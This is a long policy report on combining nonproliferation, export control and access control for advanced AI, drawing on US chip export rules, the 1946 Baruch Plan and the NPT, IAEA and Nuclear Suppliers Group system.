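# Putting nonproliferation, export controls and access control for advanced AI under one institution

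## Three kinds of control and what joining them would mean

Nonproliferation, export control and access control are three ways states limit dangerous technology. Under a nonproliferation regime, states agree not to let a technology reach more states or groups, and inspectors check that they keep the agreement. Export control laws require anyone sending a listed item, or knowledge of it, abroad to get a licence first. Access control sets rules on who may use a technology that stays where it is. All three deal mostly with dual-use technology, which has civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones; nuclear material is the standard example.

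Advanced AI is dual-use as well. A frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability at its time) can find security holes for both the people who maintain a program and those who want to break into it. No treaty yet limits who may have such models. National licensing offices control the chips, and the companies that run the models mostly decide who uses them. The literature review *International AI Institutions* counts forty-nine proposals for new international bodies for AI, and some would give one body more than one of these jobs. Whether that could work and what harm it could do depend first on what each job involves.

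### How each control works

The parties to a nonproliferation regime are states, which sign a treaty, declare what they hold and let inspectors in. Most writers on AI who look for a model of such a regime choose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Its accounting and inspections, known as "safeguards", check that a state uses its nuclear material only as declared. According to NTI's tutorial *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, inspectors compare the state's declarations with what they observe at the facility and with other information. If these do not match and the state cannot explain why, the agency's Board of Governors can report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot impose fines or prison terms itself. A report may lead to diplomatic pressure, sanctions or a call for more talks, according to UN News' *Monitoring Iran and promoting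 the peaceful use of nuclear energy* (2025).

Export control needs no treaty. A national office keeps a list of items and destinations, and exporters must apply for a licence for any shipment the list covers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles dual-use items, and its *Part 750* sets out the procedure. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS approves it, gives notice that it intends to deny it, returns it, or refers it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and is treated as having no objection if it doesn't send a recommendation with reasons by then. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through three committees, and a department that loses in the last one may appeal to the President. The whole process must finish within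 90 days, not counting several kinds of delay.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* records about 30,500 export license applications in calendar year 2025, with an average processing time of 62 days. BIS looks for breaches mainly after goods have shipped. It completed 1,840 checks on foreign recipients in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Offenders can be taken to court. The BIS *Penalties* page lists up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, a separate civil fine of $374,474 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and a ban on exporting. Buyers can still try another country, so exporting states also form informal supplier groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Members agree on a common list of controlled goods, and each applies it through its own law.

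Access control applies at the point of use. Whoever runs the technology decides who may use it, either on its own judgement or on a government's instructions. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports an example of each. Anthropic at first limited Mythos, a model unusually good at exploiting flaws in software, to partners it had picked, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. A company that hosts a model can look for breaches as they happen, because every request passes through its servers, and it usually penalises them by closing the user's account. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the firms' work as monitoring users, judging their intent and stepping in when something looks wrong, and calls the firms "de facto gatekeepers".

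### What there is to control in AI

Training and running a frontier model takes very large numbers of chips, which supply computing power, or compute. Developers measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and the largest models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> of them. Training produces a set of learned numbers, called the model weights, which make up the working model together with its architecture. Anyone who has the weights file can copy it. Most users have only hosted access, which means that they send a prompt over the internet and get an answer back, while the weights stay on the host's servers. The last thing to control is know-how, meaning what engineers know about designing chips and training models.

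The three controls reach these four things unevenly.

| | Nonproliferation regime | Export control | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inspectors could count them and visit data centres | Yes, and this is its main use in AI today | In part: a data centre can refuse to rent them out |
| Model weights | A treaty could set security rules, but a copied file is hard to find | Yes, until someone publishes them | Inside the developer only: which staff can touch the file |
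| Hosted access | Indirectly, through rules that governments impose on hosts | Disputed | Yes |
| Know-how | A treaty can forbid states to help one another | Yes, if it is unpublished | Hardly |

Chips are the easiest of the four to control because, as Baker (2024) explains in *International law and advanced AI*, one can count them, track them and withhold them, and very few companies make them. Weights have none of these properties. In January 2025 the United States put the weights of some closed models on its control list, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. But Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the rule left out any model whose weights were already public. The rule could hardly have covered these models, because once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, there is no shipment to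 license or account to close.

People can pass on know-how without sending anything abroad, and American law covers this with an unusual rule, the deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the definition, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. So a developer can export a controlled training method by explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office.

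Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, makes hosted access a concern for more than the host. Someone can send a hosted model an enormous number of questions and train a new model on the answers, which transfers some of the capability without moving the weights. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted capabilities from its models in this way. If that is right, using a model and possessing it differ only by degree, and a licensing office has some reason to care who uses it. Lawyers disagree about whether the office has the legal power to act on that concern.

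### Three requests from one company

Suppose that in December 2026 a Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur wants to build an AI business. It first tries to buy 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips, then asks an American developer for the weights of its best model, and finally asks to use that model over the internet.

BIS decides whether the chips can be exported. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Judging by the account of the older rules in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), this buyer would not have needed one a month earlier. An American-owned company in the same country still doesn't need one, as long as its supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Anywhere in the world, a supplier also needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than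 a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. That amount is equal to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so this buyer could exceed it by renting most of what it buys to such companies.

The developer decides whether to share the weights, and will normally refuse. If it agreed, no entry on the US control list would restrict the transfer, because the November rule deleted the one for model weights. BIS could still intervene with an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a particular company that it now needs a licence. The buyer could avoid needing approval from any American agency or company by downloading an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. National Law Review's *Choosing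 Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable model of its kind when it came out in June 2026.

The host also decides who can use a hosted model, under its own terms of service, unless Commerce orders otherwise by letter. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity is not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and notes how far the November rule departs from it. In June 2026 Commerce had already used an "is informed" letter to make Anthropic deny foreign nationals access to two models, an order it withdrew in stages over the following weeks.

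Nobody has to make these answers agree. BIS may refuse to approve the chip export because it thinks Malaysia is a likely smuggling route, while the host sells the same company as much use of a frontier model as it will pay for. Or BIS may approve the export and the host may close the company's account. If both refuse, the company can still run its downloaded model on chips it rents elsewhere.

The tests also differ. The November rule depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The June order depended on nationality and, for companies, place of incorporation. A California company with a parent in Beijing fails the headquarters test and passes the June one, and our Malaysian company does the reverse. A host may be unable to apply either test, since it mainly sees an account. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* reports that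 Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

### Four degrees of joining

One could respond to this by merging everything, but there are milder options, and it is useful to put them in order.

The mildest way to join them is for separate bodies to share information. BIS would tell the host that it had refused the company chips, and the host would tell BIS if the company's queries looked like distillation. Each would still make its own decisions. Sharing information is difficult even within one government. Other US departments review the same applications as BIS, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that BIS's data systems do not give them easy access to everything relevant about the reliability of the parties to a deal, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better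 Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*.

A second degree of joining keeps the offices separate but makes one control a condition of another. Baker suggests that states could deny chips to any country that breaks an AI agreement or stays out of it, in which case the Kuala Lumpur company's order would depend on what Malaysia had signed. Some such links already exist. Since January 2026, as the National Law Review article notes, Commerce has considered sales of H200-class chips to China case by case. Its conditions include a promise by cloud operators not to pass on weights trained on those chips, so the export licence also serves nonproliferation. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) creates a looser link. It obliges every state to maintain export controls on materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but leaves the licensing to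 each state.

A single licensing authority would go further. The company would file one application covering chips, weights and hosted use, and one office would decide on all three, perhaps allowing hosted use and refusing the rest. Developers and chipmakers would still own what they make. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed something close to this, an international agency that would approve both new training runs above a certain size and the deployment of models.

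In the most centralized arrangement, one institution would own the technology. It would hold the model weights and the large stocks of chips, and the company could only ask to use them. The best-known precedent is the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 but which was never created.

An institution is a "single control body" if it carries out at least two of the three kinds of control under one decision. A common licensing authority or a common owner would qualify. Separate bodies that share information or link their decisions would not, however closely they cooperate. Which functions to combine is debatable. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) assign compliance monitoring and control of inputs such as compute to one organisation and distribution of access to another, but they say a different grouping might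 work better.

### Why some want to join them and others do not

One reason to join the three kinds of control is to close gaps like the ones the Kuala Lumpur company found, where one supplier provides what another office has just refused. A second reason is speed. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, and 62 in 2025, whereas a host can open a new model to the whole world in an afternoon. A third is to reduce duplicate vetting. Under the November rule, a data centre must check its customers and the chip exporter must keep records of those checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), while the company that hosts a model screens its own users separately. Under a joint system, all three could use one list of trusted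 parties.

Opponents worry about who would hold the list. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, and OpenAI said of its own government-approved release that such a process should not become the long-term default. Even an honest authority would make mistakes, and combining the three controls would make each mistake more serious. If BIS wrongly refuses a company chips today, the other two routes stay open, but a single authority's error could wrongly close or open all three. Opponents also worry about the countries and companies that the list would leave off. When the Biden administration sorted more than 100 countries into tiers for chip exports, the European Commission objected that dozens of them would drop to "second-tier status", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds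 curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

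## The Baruch Plan of 1946: one international owner of atomic energy

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed that an international body should own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere, including in the United States. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a twelve-member body created that January. An Atomic Development Authority would hold the world's uranium, decide who could use it and watch for secret bomb-making. States would have no bomb material of their own to export, so the Authority's leases would also replace export licences, leaving control with one body.

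### From inspection to ownership

The idea came from five consultants to the State Department, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto and General Electric. They set it out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee they advised, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

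The consultants first tried to make inspection work. The obvious agreement would let every country develop atomic energy, forbid it to make bombs and send inspectors to check. But a reactor built for power also makes plutonium, and civilian and military production use the same plants for many of their steps, so inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended. They cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. The inspectors would have to know as much as the engineers they were watching, and few good scientists would want a policing job. Above all, each state would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

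The consultants proposed changing what counts as a violation. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal, whatever the owner says it is for. An inspector then has to find a mine or reactor but does not have to determine its purpose. Ownership would also help the Authority recruit inspectors, because the people who did its research and built its reactors could also inspect.

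A single international owner needed something scarce to own. Barnard and colleagues thought uranium met this need, because nobody could start a chain reaction without it. They added thorium, which can be turned into explosive material if there is some uranium to start with. Rich deposits of both occurred only in special geological conditions, and neither metal had much commercial use at the time.

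### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small changes. These problems were getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. The Authority would have a monopoly on all dangerous activities.

| Activity | Who would run it |
|---|---|
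| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority |
| Enriching uranium and making plutonium | The Authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority |
| Power reactors using "denatured" fuel | States or companies, under licence and with frequent visits |
| Small research reactors using denatured fuel | States or companies, under licence and with little inspection |
| Radioactive tracers for science and medicine, and most other research | Anyone |

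Denatured fuel was uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope so that it could still run a reactor but would not readily explode. The Authority would lease this fuel rather than sell it, and the lease would give the Authority's staff the right to enter the plants that used it. Each kilowatt from a safe power reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor that made its fuel. The Authority would run the dangerous reactors, so private operators could run only about half of any large atomic power industry.

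Denaturing was the plan's weak point. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse it, and Baruch told the UN that the public had overrated it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the main historical study written with AI in mind, concludes that the hopes placed in denaturing were misguided. If denaturing fails, the "safe" power reactors contain bomb material, and the Authority would have to either run them as well or rely on the kind of inspection its designers thought hopeless.

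The designers expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as the science advanced, and wanted the Authority to keep reviewing it. They left open which changes would need the consent of governments. They also accepted that the Authority could not defend its plants against the host country. They therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized those on its soil, other countries could seize the ones on theirs.

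### What Baruch changed and what Moscow proposed

Baruch kept most of this design. His speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) proposed giving the Authority "managerial control or ownership" over dangerous work, looser wording than the consultants had used. His main addition was a call for severe penalties, fixed in advance, for five offences ranging from illegal possession of a bomb to interference with the Authority. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such a penalty, and Baruch did not want the veto to protect violators. He argued that there would be no time for debate, since a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

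Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with a draft treaty with no international owner. According to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), the parties would promise not to use atomic weapons, forbid anyone to make or keep them, and destroy all stocks within three months. A committee would meanwhile study how to police production and what sanctions to apply. Zaidi and Dafoe write that each country would punish violations under its own law and that the veto would stay.

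The two sides disagreed most sharply about the order of steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed at the start. The American schedule began with the Authority surveying the world's uranium, so the Soviet government would have to reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs and could walk away. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. The Soviet schedule required the United States to give up its bombs before it could reliably tell whether someone else was building them.

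Zaidi and Dafoe list the early survey among the features of Baruch's version that favoured the United States. But the consultants had also put control of raw materials first. They had not required the United States to stop making bombs at the start, and they assured American readers that the country would still be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed halfway. Baruch's version kept this imbalance and made it more obvious.

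The veto probably got more attention than it deserved. Delegates privately called Baruch's clause removing it "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Several Americans, including Acheson and Wallace, thought the clause was pointless because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the voting rules were.

The Soviet position shifted during the autumn, as the historian David Holloway shows from Stalin's cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Kihss (1946), in the New York Herald Tribune article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported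 that by the day of the vote Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority. Gromyko still refused to give up the veto over sanctions.

The Commission adopted Baruch's principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Its report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and the plan got no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

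### Why it failed

One explanation attributes the plan's failure mainly to Washington. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, says that American leaders saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe while their own army was going home, and would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. Zaidi and Dafoe go further, finding that by mid-1946 the administration had lost any hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. They also find that Baruch's team preferred no deal to a compromise because it expected American dominance to last for decades. That expectation rested on poor information. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed less than four.

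A more generous offer might have failed too. Stalin had begun a crash bomb programme in August 1945, before the United States had proposed any plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either. Such a late recollection is weak evidence by itself, but the programme's start date supports it. In the Wilson Center article, Holloway reads the cables with similar caution. He argues that Stalin's attention to inspection that autumn does not show he wanted an agreement, since a reasonable-looking counterproposal also helped him deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly.

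Inspection was also an obstacle. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have given the United States enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence. Better drafting could not have solved this problem, because it would have arisen even between governments that meant to comply. International ownership may well have made it worse. The consultants saw the Authority as a way to reduce the number of inspectors needed, but it would have brought foreign geologists, foreign-run mines and foreign-run reactors into the Soviet Union.

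Writers sympathetic to the Soviet side stress that the Authority would have decided by majority, and that the majority "clearly belonged to the United States", according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021). The December vote supports this claim, since the ten countries in favour were the United States, Britain, France, China, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and the Netherlands. Moscow could expect to lose when the Authority chose where to put plants or who would get fuel. But the voting is less convincing as a full explanation, because by December Gromyko had conceded majority rule for routine inspection.

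Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, or two superpowers of equal strength. The evidence on the Soviet programme and on inspection supports their conclusion, though they caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

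### How much carries over to AI

The most hopeful lesson Zaidi and Dafoe draw is that governments will seriously consider radical schemes when a technology frightens them enough. But the support in 1946 was shallow, and it took a world war and the destruction of two cities to produce it. They point out that AI may not cause such a visible disaster before it needs to be governed.

In 1946 the US government controlled the plants it was offering to hand over. Today companies build the frontier models, so the government would have to buy or seize anything it wanted to transfer. Proposals for one joint international AI project face the same problem. Barnard and colleagues had not settled how to compensate the owners of uranium reserves, even though uranium had little commercial value at the time. Compensation would probably be harder to settle for AI, which is already a major industry.

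Their lesson about secrecy still applies when private companies develop the technology. Groves won arguments in Washington because he controlled what other officials knew, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs he had. A government negotiating over AI has to get many of the comparable facts from companies with a stake in the outcome.

It helps in one respect that two rivals already have advanced AI. The quarrel over the order of steps arose because the United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had none. If the United States and China both have advanced models, they can take the same step on the same day, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal power would have made a symmetric bargain easier to find in 1946. But the two sides have to agree that they are roughly equal, and a government that thinks it is ahead will want a schedule that keeps it ahead. Parity also doesn't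 make cheating less tempting. A state that can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful.

The consultants' best idea, making the operation illegal whatever its purpose, is also the hardest to apply to AI. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but the same data centre can train a dangerous model one month and run harmless ones the next. An Authority that owned every large stock of chips would own much of ordinary computing. If it owned less, its inspectors would again have to ask what each operator was doing. The strategic balance would be no easier to reproduce. A country that seized an atomic plant would still have needed months to make a bomb, while one that seized a data centre with the model weights on it would already have the finished model.

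Signore Galilei's blog post on the plan's relevance to AI, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. Later nuclear history partly supports this, since the governments that would not hand their plants to an international owner eventually let inspectors from the much weaker IAEA into many of them. Either the consultants were too pessimistic about inspection, or states settled for less security than the consultants thought necessary.

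## The nuclear system: a treaty, an inspectorate and a suppliers' club

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments built a looser system for nuclear technology, piece by piece, over about fifty years. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nearly every state has promised not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors check that members keep the promise. The main exporting states meet in an informal club. With one large exception, they sell reactors, fuel and related equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if the buyer accepts IAEA inspections. The treaty, the agency and the club have different memberships, and none has authority over the others.

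### The bargain

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, divides its members into two classes. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not hand them over or help anyone else make them. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from states that have the technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

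Inspection is also unequal. A state without the bomb signs a comprehensive agreement covering all its peaceful nuclear material. The five weapon states each offer the IAEA a list of facilities, from which the agency picks some to inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, they accept safeguards only on particular items. India long objected that the treaty let the states that already had the technology impose controls on everyone else. Most governments accepted these terms anyway, and by mid-2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states.

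### How safeguards work

A state first declares to the IAEA what nuclear facilities it has, how they are designed and how much material each one holds. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, mines and ore-processing plants are exempt from the accounting, and the full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, whereas Baruch's Authority would have started at the mine. A state may take material out of safeguards for a military use other than bombs, such as submarine reactors, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

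Next comes material accounting, which works much like a shop's stocktaking. For each area of a plant, the operator and the inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The answer should be zero but rarely is, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors check the figures by counting and weighing items and taking samples, and they fit seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. The glossary lists tricks they must watch for, including dummy fuel assemblies, material borrowed from another plant for the inspection, and small thefts spread over a year.

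The agency judges the size of a discrepancy against the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. This amount allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from the critical mass. How quickly inspectors need to notice a discrepancy depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

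| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As for the metals | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one, still inside used fuel | As for the metals | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

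Detection is "timely" if inspectors discover a diversion before the state can finish the bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the conversion times are worst-case estimates, which assume the state already has a secret workshop, has practised on substitute materials and has built the rest of the bomb. But the IAEA's goal for detecting the loss of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is one month, which is longer than the conversion time for the metal or its pure compounds, so inspectors could meet the goal and still find out too late. Losses are also harder to detect at large plants. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA accepts that it cannot give absolute assurance, and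 relies on the risk of early discovery to deter states from trying.

At the end of each year the agency draws a conclusion about each state. The best result is the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to an EU (2026) statement to the agency's Board of Governors, 75 states have this result and 63 more are still under evaluation.

### From a finding to the Security Council

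If the inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the 35-state Board decides whether the country has broken its agreement. A lot can happen between that decision and any penalty, as happened with Iran. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, after Iran had failed for years to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to pull out its inspectors.

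The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began. That is up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. On 30 July the agency reminded Iran that the one-month deadline for checking this stock had passed. By November 2025 the agency had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, meaning it could no longer connect its earlier measurements to the current stock.

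The Board needed a second resolution to report Iran to the Security Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, and did not pass it until 9 September 2026. The agency's statute says the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, counts three times that the Board put this off. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) presents the delay as patience that did not lead Iran to cooperate better. The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and because both have vetoes in the Council, Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls action there unlikely. Iran's ambassador told the Board that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites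 impossible. In November 2026, Western governments were still asking Iran to let inspectors into those sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

The same step had worked better in 2006, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. The step worked better then because the five permanent members were willing to act together, not because the IAEA had more power than it has now.

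### Making inspection a condition of trade

The NPT already linked exports to inspection. Under Article III.2, no member may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. The article does not list the equipment, so in 1971 a group of exporting states began meeting under a Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list. It became known as the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers a requirement for safeguards in the buyer's country.

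In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporters, including the Soviet Union and the United States, met in London the next year and founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). France had not joined the treaty or the Zangger Committee, but it joined the NSG. The NSG published its guidelines in 1978 and then did almost nothing as a group for over a decade.

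Under both lists, a buyer could put an imported reactor under safeguards and still run another plant without inspection, secretly or openly. To close this gap, NSG members agreed in Warsaw in 1992 to make significant new nuclear exports to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, present and future. The Zangger Committee was still discussing such a rule thirteen years later (United Nations, 2005).

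At the Warsaw meeting, members also agreed on a second list, for dual-use goods, which had 67 categories according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Members now tell one another when they refuse a licence for these goods, and a member that wants to approve the same sale must first consult the one that refused it. This makes it harder for a buyer to go from one exporter to the next until someone agrees.

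The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019) contains the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own account of how it works. The group has 48 member governments but no formal secretariat or general budget. It adopts guidelines by consensus and does not decide on licences collectively. The IAEA is not a member and takes no part in the group's work. A licensing officer in Ottawa or Tokyo can still rely on IAEA inspections instead of sending someone to examine the buyer's whole nuclear programme. The buyer, in turn, has a commercial reason to let the inspectors in.

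This is the second degree of joining, in which one control is a condition of another. It needs much less agreement than a common authority would, since France was able to join the suppliers' club while staying out of the treaty. But each link depends on a separate government's decision, and that government may make an exception.

### What failed and what governments repaired

Iraq exposed the largest gap in the original safeguards. It was an NPT member, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, some of it in other buildings at the same centre. The agency had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but had hardly tried to establish whether they were complete. Iraq had also bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build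 listed equipment, so the NSG drew up its second list in 1992.

The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform plan, Programme 93+2. Existing agreements allowed some of its measures, but the rest needed new legal powers, and in 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol that states could sign to grant them. A state with a protocol also has to report on its uranium mines, its manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal traces of past nuclear work.

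The Additional Protocol is voluntary. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* finds that 137 of 188 non-nuclear-armed states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force at the end of 2024. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 and applied it until 2006, then again from 2016 to 2021. So the states that most need the stronger inspections, those with something to hide, can refuse them or end them.

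The system failed differently in North Korea, where inspectors did catch the problem. In 1992 they compared samples with North Korea's account of its plutonium and concluded that it had probably separated more than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision after talks with the United States, then left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2005 the NSG agreed that suppliers and buyers should arrange fallback safeguards in case the IAEA can no longer do its job in a country. But the treaty's exit clause is unchanged, so a state can still learn what it needs to build a bomb while it is a member and then give notice that it is leaving.

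The network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the head of Pakistan's enrichment programme, evaded the export rules. Khan and partners in more than 30 countries supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and one of their suppliers was a factory in Malaysia, which was not an NSG member. A suppliers' club can bind only its members, and by the time governments exposed the network in 2004, manufacturing skill had spread well beyond them. The NSG then added a "catch-all" rule covering unlisted goods that may be meant for a weapons programme, and the Security Council passed Resolution 1540 the same year. Investigators later found digital bomb designs on computers belonging to the network's Swiss members, but could not establish how many other copies existed.

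In 2008 the NSG waived its own rule for India, allowing nuclear trade even though India has nuclear weapons, is outside the treaty and does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. The United States had lobbied hard for this, while Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others had objected that it had too few conditions. In return for the waiver, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing.

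The exemption brought more Indian plants under inspection, which three decades of refusing nuclear trade had not done. But it gave India the benefit that other states had received for renouncing nuclear weapons, and Pakistan has asked for equal treatment ever since. Suppliers who set rules by consensus can still make an exception when a powerful member wants one. A single authority might also have granted the exemption, because the same governments would presumably have sat on its board.

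Governments have done least about enrichment. The NPT lets any member enrich uranium for peaceful use, in plants that could also make bomb material. One response is a fuel bank, meant to remove the excuse for building such plants. The IAEA stocked it in Kazakhstan in 2019, and it can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for the core of one large reactor. The agency owns the uranium and will sell it to a member whose normal supply has broken down for political reasons, provided the member has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the agency has no unresolved questions about diversion of nuclear material there.

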